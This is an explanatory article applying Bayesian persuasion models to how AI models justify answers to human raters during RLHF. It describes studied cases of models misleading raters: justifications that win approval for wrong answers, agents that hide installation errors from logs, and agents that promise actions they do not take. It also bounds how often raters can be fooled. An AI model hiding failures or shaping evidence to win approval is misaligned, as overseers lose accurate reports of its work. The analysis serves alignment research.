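# Bayesian persuasion and strategic disclosure models of how AI systems justify their answers to human raters

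## How raters judge AI answers, and what the model shows them

Bayesian persuasion and strategic disclosure are economic models in which one party chooses what information another party sees, and the other party then makes a decision that matters to both. Economists have worked on such models since the early 1980s, usually with prosecutors, lobbyists and sellers as examples. The same situation arises when people judge the output of an AI system. A language model, a program that produces text, answers a question and gives reasons for its answer. A person reads both and decides whether the answer is good, so the decision rests partly on material from the system being judged. The developer collects many of these decisions to train the model or measure how well it works.

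The rater is the person who judges the model's answer. The justification is everything the model offers in support of that answer, including arguments, quotations, citations, test results and worked steps. A rater who could easily establish the truth alone would hardly need a justification. Many raters can't, and what they can learn from a justification depends on how it was produced.

### From one verdict to a trained model

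In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a model picked one of two possible answers to a question about a long story and wrote a short argument for it. Raters had the question, the story, both options and the model's argument, and three minutes to decide which option was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly fifteen minutes' reading, so a rater could look up a quotation and skim around it but could not read the whole story. For computer programs, raters had up to ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases.

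Commercial raters often work under similar limits. Raters of an earlier Google chatbot had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, on subjects in which they had no specific expertise, from medication doses to state laws, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in OSNews' *Google’s AI Chatbot Is Trained by Humans Who Say They’re Overworked*. In a Guardian report that Antonio Casilli reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, a later rater of Google's AI described seeing a prompt and two responses, choosing the one that fitted the guidelines better and rating it for violations. Google says such ratings help measure its systems and do not directly affect its models, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. Conditions vary. Nieman Lab describes a freelance journalist who works mostly in 30-minute blocks, reading anonymised chat histories and scoring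 the responses against a rubric.

Training consumes far more verdicts than people can give, so developers train a second model to predict them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. Raters compare answers in pairs, and training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula:

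P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, there is a 73% chance that the rater prefers it. If it scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. These chances depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. This means that no particular score shows that an answer is correct.

In the last stage, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model moves too far from its starting version. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is the main form of feedback training, meaning any training that rewards outputs for being rated highly by raters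 or by a model that predicts their ratings. If the justification about the story helped to win the rater's vote, the reward model can learn to score such justifications highly, and the next version of the language model will produce more of them.

After a model's initial training, developers no longer rely on feedback training alone. Where a computer can check the result, as in much of mathematics and programming, they can reward correct results directly. AI systems also supply a growing share of the verdicts. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* excerpts a 2025 WIRED story that cites internal documents suggesting that a contractor was using its raters to train a Google system to rate responses automatically. But Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Cox (2026) reported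 in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI had thousands of contractors helping to improve its models. Several had been fired for using AI to do the work, so a "human" verdict may sometimes come from a machine.

### Correct, approved and high-scoring answers

It is easy to confuse whether an answer is correct, whether the rater approves it, and how the reward model scores it. Wen and colleagues defined each one separately in the programming half of their experiment. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's benchmark tests, 34 on average. It counted as approved if a student with ten minutes to examine it thought it was probably right. The training reward depended only on the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. A program that failed on large inputs could therefore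 be wrong and still earn the full reward and the student's approval.

The reward can differ from raters' approval because the reward model only estimates that approval. In an early Anthropic demonstration described by Lambert, researchers split a set of rater comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, the language model's score kept rising on that reward model but not on the other. Such errors can be serious, but a person who reads the resulting text has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong.

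Raters may approve wrong answers or reject correct ones because they are hurried, lack expertise or rely on shortcuts. A second look by the same kind of rater helps much less with these errors. The reward model learns from raters' choices, so it picks up their weaknesses. An argument that exploits one of these weaknesses can score well with both the reward model and the rater.

The form of the question also matters. Some interfaces ask the rater to approve or reject an answer with a thumbs up or down. Others ask for a choice between two answers, and the rater often has to favour one even if both are wrong. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in such data is often not correct, only better than the alternative. The reasoning is easiest to follow in the simpler approve-or-reject case.

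The most useful measure of failure in that case is the wrong-approval rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Statisticians call it the false positive rate. This rate rose after feedback training in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The overall approval rate is not a substitute, because it also rises when a model gets more answers right.

### When a rater should approve

To work out how sure a rater should be before approving an answer, the standard treatment starts from the prior, the probability that the answer is correct before the rater has seen the justification. If a model gets 60 of every 100 questions of some kind right, and the rater knows this, the prior is 60%.

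Now suppose that some justifications contain a quotation that seems to match the answer. Such a quotation comes with 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, since a passage can look supportive out of context. Per 100 answers:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a matching quotation | 54 | 16 | 70 | 77% |
| Without one | 6 | 24 | 30 | 20% |
| All answers | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |

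The last column holds the posteriors, the probabilities that the answer is correct after the rater has seen what the justification contains. Bayes' rule is the general form of the division that produces them. With c for "correct", w for "wrong" and e for the evidence in the justification,

P(c given e) = P(c) × P(e given c) / [P(c) × P(e given c) + P(w) × P(e given w)]

For the quotation this is 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.70, or 77%. The rule uses two rates: how often a correct answer would come with such a quotation, and how often a wrong answer would. The second rate matters just as much as the first, but raters seldom know it.

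Whether 77% is enough depends on the stakes. Let the rater gain G by approving a correct answer, lose L by approving a wrong one, and get nothing by rejecting. If p is the posterior, approving is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is at least zero when

p ≥ L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the approval threshold. If a wrong approval loses three times what a correct approval gains, the threshold is 3/4, and if it loses nineteen times as much, the threshold is 95%. When rejection also has consequences, the same formula holds, but G becomes the advantage of approving a correct answer over rejecting it, and L the advantage of rejecting a wrong answer over approving it. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) uses a general model of a decision-maker with two options and sets the loss from approving wrongly at q and the loss from rejecting wrongly at 1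 − q, so the threshold is q.

The rater's threshold depends on the G and L that the rater faces, which may differ from the developer's. In the story task, Wen and colleagues paid raters $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, whether they accepted or rejected the answer. G and L are therefore both $1.50, and the threshold is one half. This is a sensible way to pay for accuracy, but it would be a poor guide to raters' behaviour if the answers were about drug doses.

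With a threshold of 75%, the rater in the example approves the 70 answers that have a matching quotation and rejects the rest. The rater approves 16 of the 40 wrong answers, a wrong-approval rate of 40%. The share of approved answers that are wrong is a different figure and usually a lower one, here 16 in 70, or 23%. Taking G as 1 and L as 3, the rater earns 54 − 48 = 6 per 100 answers. The quotations therefore help the rater a little, since rejecting everything would earn nothing and knowing exactly which answers were right would earn 60.

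The calculation assumed that 40% of wrong answers come with a matching quotation, but further training may change that share. If it rises to half, 20 wrong answers have one, the posterior falls to 54/74, or 73%, and a rater who knows about the change should stop approving. A rater who doesn't know will keep approving as before and end up with 54 − 60 = −6, which is worse than with no justifications.

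### Sender and receiver

In economics, the "sender" chooses what information to show, and the "receiver" sees it and makes a decision. Here the model is the sender and the rater is the receiver. The comparison is useful even if the model has no intentions, because reinforcement learning favours justifications that score well, and the result can look much as if someone had picked them to do so.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that a sender can often gain by choosing what information a receiver gets, even if the receiver updates by Bayes' rule and knows that the sender chose it out of self-interest. The table above shows why. The two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average 60%, the same as the prior. This holds for any evidence if the rater applies Bayes' rule with the right rates, so no justification can make such a rater more confident on average.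 But approval depends on whether the rater's confidence in each answer clears the threshold. The rater would reject every answer at 60%. Once the quotations sort the answers into a 77% group and a 20% group, the 70 answers in the 77% group clear the threshold.

Researchers have begun to ask how much a human judge can learn from an AI that chooses which evidence to show. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applies the definitions of sender and receiver to language models, and *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) measures how much the receiver can gain. In the latter paper's model, an AI system sees a string of zeros and ones, and a human who knows only the prior tries to guess each digit. The human gains from correct guesses, while the AI gains whenever the human guesses 1. Even if the AI picks, among the policies that are best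 for itself, the one most useful to the human, the human does at most 1.5 times as well as by guessing from the prior alone. In one six-digit example the factor is 39/31, or about 1.26, so the human can still benefit from an AI with a different aim.

The answer in other settings depends on what the sender can do, and three families of models assume different things about this. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender fixes in advance a rule for which justification appears with correct answers and which with wrong ones, and the receiver knows the rule. In models of hard evidence, the sender decides case by case what to show and may withhold evidence, but can show only true things that the receiver can check. In cheap talk, the sender can say anything, true or false, without penalty.

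Fréchette and colleagues fit all three into one model by varying whether the sender can make false statements and how likely the sender is to be held to a rule announced beforehand. Their model predicts that raising this likelihood helps the receiver when the sender could otherwise lie, and hurts the receiver when the sender could only have withheld information. An AI model's justification usually mixes claims the rater can check with claims the rater can't. The rater can look up the quotation from the story, but may have no way to verify the next sentence, which explains why the quotation settles the matter.

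## Writing a rating procedure down as a game

Which of these models fits a rating procedure depends on who moves and in what order, what each party knows, and what each gains. Reasonable people can specify these differently for the same procedure.

The first thing to specify is the state, the fact that matters to the rater but that the rater can't see directly. For a question about a story, the state is whether the answer is correct. For an agent, an AI that carries out tasks with software tools, it may be what the agent did, such as whether an installation failed. In economic models, chance usually settles the state before the sender acts, but here the sender is the AI, which also wrote the answer. The simplest remedy is to take the answer as given, use the AI's accuracy on such questions as the prior, and study only the choice of justification. This works for the story task but not for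 an agent whose actions affect both how well the job goes and what the log shows.

The sender can be a single output, the trained policy or the developer. A single output fits the picture of a model finding the most convincing argument for the case at hand. Nothing then ties the output to what the model does in other cases, so the game has no commitment. The trained policy, which is the model's whole way of turning questions into outputs, is the better choice when thousands of outputs come from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The developer is the sender when a company decides what appears on the rater's screen, for instance by attaching test results to every program.

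These senders have different objectives. Feedback training rewards a policy according to the reward model's score, whether or not the answer is right. A developer may want accurate answers, or good ratings to publish. The rater, as the receiver, may be limited to approving or rejecting the answer, or may also be able to look up a quotation, run a test or decline to judge.

The interface partly determines which parts of the justification can be false. If it copies quotations directly from the story, a quotation can mislead only through what it leaves out. The sender also may not know the state. A model that can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones can't deliberately present them differently, although real support for the wrong ones may still be harder to find.

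### What commitment means for a trained model

Under full commitment, the sender fixes its reporting policy in advance and can't depart from it case by case, and the receiver knows the policy. A model with frozen weights comes close to meeting the first two conditions. Its wording can still vary randomly, because a reporting policy may be random. As long as the questions are of the same kind, the share of correct answers that come with matching quotations will be the same for every rater, and so will the share of wrong answers that do. The next round of training may change both shares.

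The condition on the receiver is the one most likely to fail, because a rater who judges hundreds of outputs and never learns which were wrong can't estimate the rates. The developer could supply them by running the frozen model on questions with known answers and telling raters, for example, that 77% of answers with a matching quotation were correct. Without such figures, raters rely on beliefs they formed elsewhere, and fixing the weights doesn't help them.

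Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who announces a reporting policy that takes effect only with probability x. Otherwise the sender sees the state and picks the message freely, and the receiver can't tell which has happened. The model reduces to Bayesian persuasion at x = 1 and to cheap talk at x = 0.

In their main example, a government wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report on the economy, which is good or bad with equal probability. The firm makes a large investment (2) if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, none if it is at least 75% sure that it is bad, and a small one (1) in between. At x = 1, the government does best with a report that only partly reveals the state of the economy, and investment averages 1.5. At x = 2/3, the firm would no longer trust that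 report enough to invest 2, so the government commissions one that fully reveals the state. Average investment is then 4/3, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Below 2/3, even a fully revealing report can't get the firm to invest 2, and average investment drops to 1.

A receiver can therefore gain when the sender's commitment weakens, but a small further weakening can destroy communication. The rating example has a similar sudden drop in approval. Suppose there are 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, the rater's threshold is 75%, and the announced rule is that only correct answers get the label "verified". If the rule operates with probability x and every answer gets the label otherwise, then 60 correct and 40(1 − x) wrong answers get it. At x = 0.5, exactly 75% of the labelled answers are correct, and a rater who knows x approves all 80. At x = 0.49, the correct share falls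 just below 75%, so the rater approves none.

Verifiable evidence can replace commitment. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved a version of this, as Kamenica's 2019 review of the field reports. In their model, the sender publicly chooses a test, privately sees the result, and can then send only verifiable messages about it. Under their assumptions, the outcome is the same as under full commitment, because a receiver who knows about the test treats a missing result as a bad one. A developer who announces that the same 20 tests will run on every program is roughly in this position.

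It matters that the choice of test is public. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender chooses its tests privately, so it can depart from what the receiver expects both in what it looks for and in what it shows. An agent that runs ten tests and reports only the one that passed departs in both ways. Escudé (2023) also studies a sender who learns covertly, and finds that equilibrium requires deterring the sender from undetectably worsening the meaning of its messages. For example, a report that the tests passed is weak evidence if the agent could have switched to easier tests without the rater knowing.

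A sender who already knows the state cannot always match its commitment payoff by using verifiable evidence. According to *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Titova and Zhang showed that a sender who cares only about the receiver's action can do so exactly when some optimal policy involves no randomness and full disclosure wouldn't give the sender a higher payoff. With only two states, correct and wrong, the best policy often gives the favourable message to a random share of the wrong answers, which violates the condition.

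### When training rewards what the rater believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what can happen when raters see only part of what an agent did. Their rater sees a log, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the agent's work by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF proceeds as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited data it therefore favours the policy with the highest J_obs, the average value that the rater believes the work to have, over the one with the highest J, its average real value. The two differ by the rater's errors:

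J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Here E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate. Suppose no policy is best by both J_obs and J. The trained policy, which is best by J_obs, then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation as a rise in both E⁺ and J_obs compared with the truly best policy, and overjustification as a fall in both E⁻ and J. They prove that at least one of the two must occur, assuming that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

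Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Scott Emmons, a co-author, illustrated them in AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* with a child told to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents notice, which disturbs them while they try to watch television.

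Both failures appear in small software examples from the paper. In one, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can try to add CUDA, a package for computing on graphics chips. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, success is worth 11, and a failed attempt is worth −4, or −5 if the agent suppressed the error message. Attempts succeed half the time. If the log shows only the drivers, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failure. The rater therefore values that log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2, which is higher than the −4 for an openly reported failure.

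In the other example, an agent has installed Python and can try to add NumPy, a mathematics package. Python alone is worth 1, both are worth 6, and a failed attempt is worth 0. Attempts again succeed half the time. The standard log records only errors. A longer log also records success, but the rater dislikes reading it, a penalty set here at 1. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, this suspicious rater gives only a 10% chance that the agent installed it. A success that isn't logged therefore looks worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 to the rater.

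| What the agent does | Real average value (J) | Value the rater believes (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries NumPy, standard log | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Tries NumPy, long log | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stops after Python | 1.0 | 1.5 |

For each task, training selects the policy with the highest value in the last column. For CUDA, that policy hides errors, which is deceptive inflation, and for NumPy it produces the long log, which is overjustification. A more suspicious rater would fix the CUDA case, because logging errors would have the highest value if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6. The NumPy case can't be fixed by making the rater more trusting, because once the rater gives a quiet success more than a 30% chance, the agent's best policy is to skip NumPy and still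 get credit for it.

In this model, if the rater knows the policy and reasons perfectly, J_obs equals J and the problem disappears. If the agent always tries CUDA and hides failures, the rater can infer a failure from a log that mentions only the drivers, and values it at −5. A sender rewarded for approvals could still gain by choosing what such a rater sees, but Lang and colleagues' agent is rewarded according to the rater's average estimate.

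Developers could instead account for the rater's limited view when they fit the reward model. In simulations by Lang and colleagues, this produced the truly best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had missed it. It failed in the CUDA case above because the rater's choices were compatible with several sets of values, some of which favour hiding errors. The method also requires knowing what raters believe, which can differ from person to person. The theory also doesn't cover agents that directly tell the rater how things went, which is what most justifications do.

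### Where researchers have applied persuasion to AI

*Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first framework to bring Bayesian persuasion into AI alignment. The sender is a small language model and the receiver is a larger one, so there is no human rater. For each problem, another model writes seven pieces of information that stress different aspects of the problem. The small model commits to a rule for turning such information into a signal, and the large model answers after seeing the signal. With GPT-2, an old and very small model, as the sender, the average performance of various larger models rose by 16.1% in mathematics and 13.7% in programming.

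Bai and colleagues also proved that a theoretical version of the method falls short of the best fixed rule by an average amount per round that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The bound on this shortfall gets weaker as the number of possible responses grows, which is a serious limitation for language. More importantly for rating, the small model is rewarded in training when the large one gives better answers. The framework shows that a sender can help a receiver, but it doesn't test a sender that profits from the receiver's mistakes.

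Other researchers have studied how the receiver learns the sender's policy. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* keeps the standard assumption of commitment. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) describes how Li and colleagues write the sender's policy into the receiver's prompt, and proposes instead that the sender explain its policy in the conversation. Explaining the policy this way suits open-ended dialogue better, but the explanation could itself be false.

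*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) applies the theory directly to RLHF. Shin instructed six models, including the now superseded Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to open files one at a time. In 60 sessions with plain wording, none complied, although at least 90% of the replies promised to. Shin argues that RLHF has shaped such replies into a "persuasion-optimal signal".

The experiments show that an agent's text can be a poor guide to its actions, but they don't establish persuasion. Nine people judged 29 sessions from the text alone, and the majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Successful persuasion should win the model credit, but here raters withheld it even when the model had complied. Shin also cites a kappa of 0.130, which measures how much raters agreed with one another, not what they believed. Supporting the claim of persuasion would require the share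 of non-compliant sessions that raters accepted as compliant, and a comparison of models before and after RLHF.

Shin's proof also counts against persuasion. It assumes that the part of behaviour the text fails to predict is statistically independent of the text. If compliance is yes-or-no and the text leaves some doubt about it, this assumption can hold only if every text implies the same probability of compliance. Economists call such uninformative talk "babbling", the description that Shin rejects. The data also give reason for caution about commitment. Three of the six models complied fully when the prompt mentioned a deadline, so rates measured under one wording may not hold under another, even if the weights are the same.

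### Objections to using these models for AI

Readers on AI alignment forums have objected that an AI developer, unlike a judge facing a prosecutor, chooses the sender's reward and so could penalise the model for failing to reveal the state. This is the right approach where a computer can check the result, and the developer then doesn't need a theory of persuasion. Elsewhere, the developer can't apply the penalty without knowing the state, and has to rely on what raters believe.

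The developer can still choose how the reward depends on that belief. Suppose the model's reward were the square of the rater's posterior. With a prior of 60%, revealing everything would earn 0.6 on average and revealing nothing would earn 0.36, so a committed sender would reveal everything. But if raters don't know the policy, the same scheme rewards any statement that pushes their confidence towards 100%, whether or not it is true.

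Another objection, that nobody can list all possible states of the world in advance, doesn't apply to most rating tasks because they don't need a complete list. If the rater's gain depends only on whether the answer is correct, two states (correct and incorrect) are enough to define the wrong-approval rate. If some errors are dangerous and others trivial, they need separate states, because a single rate would hide the difference. The list should be based on the decisions the rater has to make, though it will still miss errors that nobody thought to include.

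The forum discussion also includes the complaint that Bayesian persuasion assumes a truthful sender, when the real worry is that an AI will lie. This is only partly right, because the theory doesn't restrict what the sender says. A policy may attach "I checked this carefully" to wrong answers as well as correct ones, and the receiver judges the phrase by how often it accompanies each. But the sender can't misrepresent those frequencies. If raters don't know them, the theory doesn't apply as it stands, and its results are best read as a benchmark for an unusually well-informed rater. The same is true if an AI influences people in ways that have nothing to do with Bayes' rule.

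The table matches common rating procedures to models.

| Rating procedure | Suitable model |
|---|---|
| The weights are frozen, and raters know how often each kind of justification comes with correct and wrong answers | Bayesian persuasion |
| The developer announces a reporting rule, but outputs follow it only some of the time | Partial commitment, as in Lipnowski and colleagues |
| The developer publicly fixes a test for every answer; the sender can withhold the result but not alter it | Bayesian persuasion, by Gentzkow and Kamenica's result |
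| The model chooses which genuine quotations or test results to show | Hard evidence |
| Raters see only claims they can't check and don't know the model's record | Cheap talk, with allowance for mistaken beliefs |
| Raters see a log or final product of an agent's work, and their ratings train the agent | The model of Lang and colleagues |
| A computer checks the whole result | None needed |

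## Calculating how often a rational rater can be led to approve wrong answers

When raters know how often each kind of justification comes with correct and with wrong answers, Bayesian persuasion limits how often they can be led to approve wrong answers. The limit depends only on the prior and the approval threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the calculation with a courtroom example that applies directly to rating.

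### The prosecutor and the judge

A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but the law requires a full report of the result.

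With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation raises the conviction rate to 60%. It points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, which is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants. Half of these 60 people are guilty, which just meets the judge's standard, so she convicts them all, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

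Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 hard questions right and the rater's threshold is one half. Its reporting policy attaches a clean worked solution to all 30 correct answers and to 30 of the 70 wrong ones. The other 40 wrong answers come with visibly broken working. The rater approves the 60 answers with clean solutions, so the wrong-approval rate is 30/70, or 43%.

The rater reasons correctly here but gains nothing from the justifications. The rater judges 70 of the 100 answers correctly (30 approvals and 40 rejections), and rejecting everything would have done just as well. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the rater never gains when there is a single yes-or-no question, both mistakes are equally bad and the sender uses its best policy. A simple scoring scheme shows why. Each answer earns one point if the rater judges it correctly and another if the rater approves it. A wrong answer scores 1 whatever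 the rater does, and a correct answer scores at most 2, so the average score is at most 1.3 when 30% of answers are correct. Approvals account for 0.6 of that, which leaves at most 0.7 for the rater's accuracy.

The human's gain in the six-digit example depends on the digits being correlated. If the digits are independent, the AI can treat each one as a separate question, and the human again does no better than guessing from the prior.

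### Why posteriors must average to the prior

The prosecutor can't get more than 60% because the judge's posteriors have to average to her prior. The proof takes two lines. Let m be one of the justifications that a rater might see, and P(m) the share of answers that come with it. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(m) × P(c given m) = P(c and m)

Now add this up over all possible justifications. Every correct answer comes with exactly one of them, so the right-hand sides add up to the share of answers that are correct:

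Σ P(m) × P(c given m) = P(c)

In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that a sender can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior p. Suppose the sender wants justification m to accompany a share w of all answers and leave the rater with posterior q. The sender then shows m with probability qw/p when the answer is correct and (1 − q)w/(1 − p) when it is wrong. For the clean worked solution, p is 0.3, q is 0.5 and w is 0.6, which gives 0.3/0.3 = 1 for correct answers and 0.3/0.7 = 3/7 for wrong ones. The sender can therefore find the best policy by considering only how to spread posteriors around the prior, ignoring the wording of justifications.

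### Finding the best policy on a graph

Concavification is a graphical method for solving this problem. The horizontal axis shows the rater's posterior, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the sender's payoff. If the sender gets 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, the graph is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it.

A policy that leads to two posteriors corresponds to two points on this graph. Because the posteriors average to the prior, the policy's average payoff is the height at the prior of the straight line between those points. Full revelation uses the points at posteriors 0 and 1, which give a height of 0.3 at the prior of 0.3. Posteriors of 0.1 and 0.5 give 0.5, and moving the left-hand point to 0 raises this to 0.6. This is the maximum, because moving the right-hand point above 0.5 makes the line less steep, and moving it below 0.5 loses the rater's approval.

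Repeating this for every prior traces the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upward) that lies on or above the original graph. The curve's height at each prior is the sender's best possible payoff. For approve-or-reject decisions, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to the threshold, then stays flat.

The two ends of the best line correspond to the rejected and approved answers. Rejected answers are all certainly wrong, because moving any correct ones into the approved group would raise approvals and increase the share of that group that is correct. An approved answer's probability of being correct is exactly at the threshold, because if it were higher, more wrong answers could be added to the group. The result doesn't depend on the rater approving when exactly indifferent, since attaching clean solutions to slightly fewer than 30 wrong answers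 would put the posterior just above one half. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that the sender's payoff is robust in this way in almost all models with finitely many states and actions.

The same method works for other rewards. If the sender's reward were proportional to the rater's posterior, the graph would be a straight line and every policy would give the same average reward. The reward discussed earlier, the square of the posterior, has a graph that curves upward, so full revelation was best there. The sender benefits from pushing posteriors just over a threshold and no further because the rater's verdict is yes or no.

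Concavification can also handle raters with different thresholds, as Kamenica and Gentzkow noted in a 2009 working paper. Suppose half the raters have a threshold of 50% and half have a threshold of 80%, and the sender can't tell who will see which answer. With a prior of 30%, a policy that aims for a posterior of 50% puts 60% of answers in the favourable group, but only half the raters approve them, so the approval rate is 30%. Aiming for 80% puts 37.5% of answers in that group, and everyone approves them. The sender does better by satisfying the strict raters, which protects the lenient ones too. This holds whenever more than 37.5% of the raters are strict.

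### Formulas for any prior and threshold

Suppose first that the prior p is below the threshold t. A rational rater approves only when the posterior is at least t, so at least a share t of approved answers is correct. Correct answers make up only a share p of all answers, so t times the approval rate can't exceed p:

approval rate ≤ p / t

At most a share 1 − t of the approved answers is wrong. Wrong approved answers are therefore at most p(1 − t)/t of all answers, and dividing by the share of answers that are wrong gives

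wrong-approval rate ≤ p(1 − t) / [t(1 − p)]

A policy reaches both limits if it attaches the convincing justification to every correct answer and to this share of the wrong ones. When t is one half, the second formula reduces to p/(1 − p), the rate in Yachbes and Tardos' optimal policy.

If the rater gains G from approving a correct answer and loses L from approving a wrong one, the limit can also be written as the ratio of correct to wrong answers multiplied by G/L. Doubling L therefore halves the limit.

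If p is at or above t, the rater would approve without any justification, so a sender who reveals nothing gets every wrong answer approved. In both cases, at least a share t of the approved answers is correct.

| Prior p | Threshold t | Highest approval rate | Highest wrong-approval rate | Wrong answers approved, per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% | 300 of 700 |
| 30% | 80% | 37.5% | 11% | 75 of 700 |
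| 50% | 80% | 62.5% | 25% | 125 of 500 |
| 90% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100 of 100 |

### Why a more accurate model can leave raters less protected

With a threshold of 80%, a model that is right half the time can get at most a quarter of its errors approved, while a model that is right 90% of the time can get all of them approved. Because the more accurate model makes fewer errors, its maximum number of approved errors is still slightly lower, at 100 per 1,000 answers compared with 125. As accuracy improves, this maximum rises from 75 when the model is right 30% of the time to 200 when it is right 80% of the time, then falls.

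A rater who approves every answer from the model that is right 90% of the time is acting sensibly. An 80% approval threshold means a wrong approval loses four times what a correct one gains. If a correct approval is worth 1, approving all 1,000 answers earns the rater 900 − 400 = 500, and rejecting them all earns nothing. The rater would earn 900 if they knew which answers were wrong, but the sender has no reason to tell them.

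This is a problem for both evaluation and training. A report that 90% of approved answers are correct doesn't show whether raters caught any errors. If raters approve everything, training on their verdicts won't favour correct answers over wrong ones.

Telling raters how accurate the model is on different kinds of question can restore some protection. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 answers are on easy questions, with 98% correct, and 200 are on hard ones, with 58% correct, so overall accuracy is still 90%. On the easy questions, the prior is above the threshold, so raters may approve all 16 errors. On the hard ones, they can be led to approve at most 29 of the 84 errors, or 35%. The maximum number of wrong approvals falls from 100 to 45 without any change to the model or the justifications.

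### Why other forms of communication can't exceed the limit

The prosecutor had to report the result of the investigation honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove in their web appendix that a sender who could lie, stay silent or choose its words case by case would do no better, as long as the receiver is rational.

The proof covers any game in which a sender privately learns something about the state and then chooses a message, possibly at a cost. This includes cheap talk (all messages cost the same), hard evidence (false messages are infinitely costly), and cases where lying is only unpleasant or risky.

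In an equilibrium of such a game, neither side would gain by behaving differently, and the receiver draws correct inferences. We can replace every message that leads the receiver to approve with "approve", and every message that leads the receiver to reject with "reject". A receiver who sees only "approve" will still approve, because approving was the best choice after each message it replaced. The same answers therefore win approval, but the sender is now honestly following a fixed reporting policy. Since a sender who can commit to a policy can match the result of any such game, no game lets the sender do better than the best policy with commitment. In many games the sender does much worse. In cheap talk, for example, a sender who always wants approval may be unable to persuade the receiver at all.

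In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) call the step from messages to recommendations a revelation principle. They list the conditions for using it to find the best policy, including that any policy is possible and that using information takes the receiver no effort. The ceiling in the approve-or-reject case requires only that the rater approves when a correctly calculated posterior is at least t, so it also holds when the model and the rater exchange several messages, or when a second model argues the other side.

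### When some errors are worse than others

Treating messages as recommendations gives another way to find the best policy, which is easier when there are more than two states. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, describe a policy by how often it recommends each action in each state, and require that the receiver be willing to follow the recommendation.

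Suppose that out of 100 answers, 50 are correct, 40 contain a minor error and 10 contain a dangerous one. Approving a correct answer gains the rater 1, approving a minor error loses 1, and approving a dangerous one loses 9. Approving everything would earn 50 − 40 − 90 = −80, so without further information the rater rejects everything. If a_c, a_m and a_d are the shares of each kind that the policy recommends for approval, the rater will follow the recommendation when

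50a_c − 40a_m − 90a_d ≥ 0

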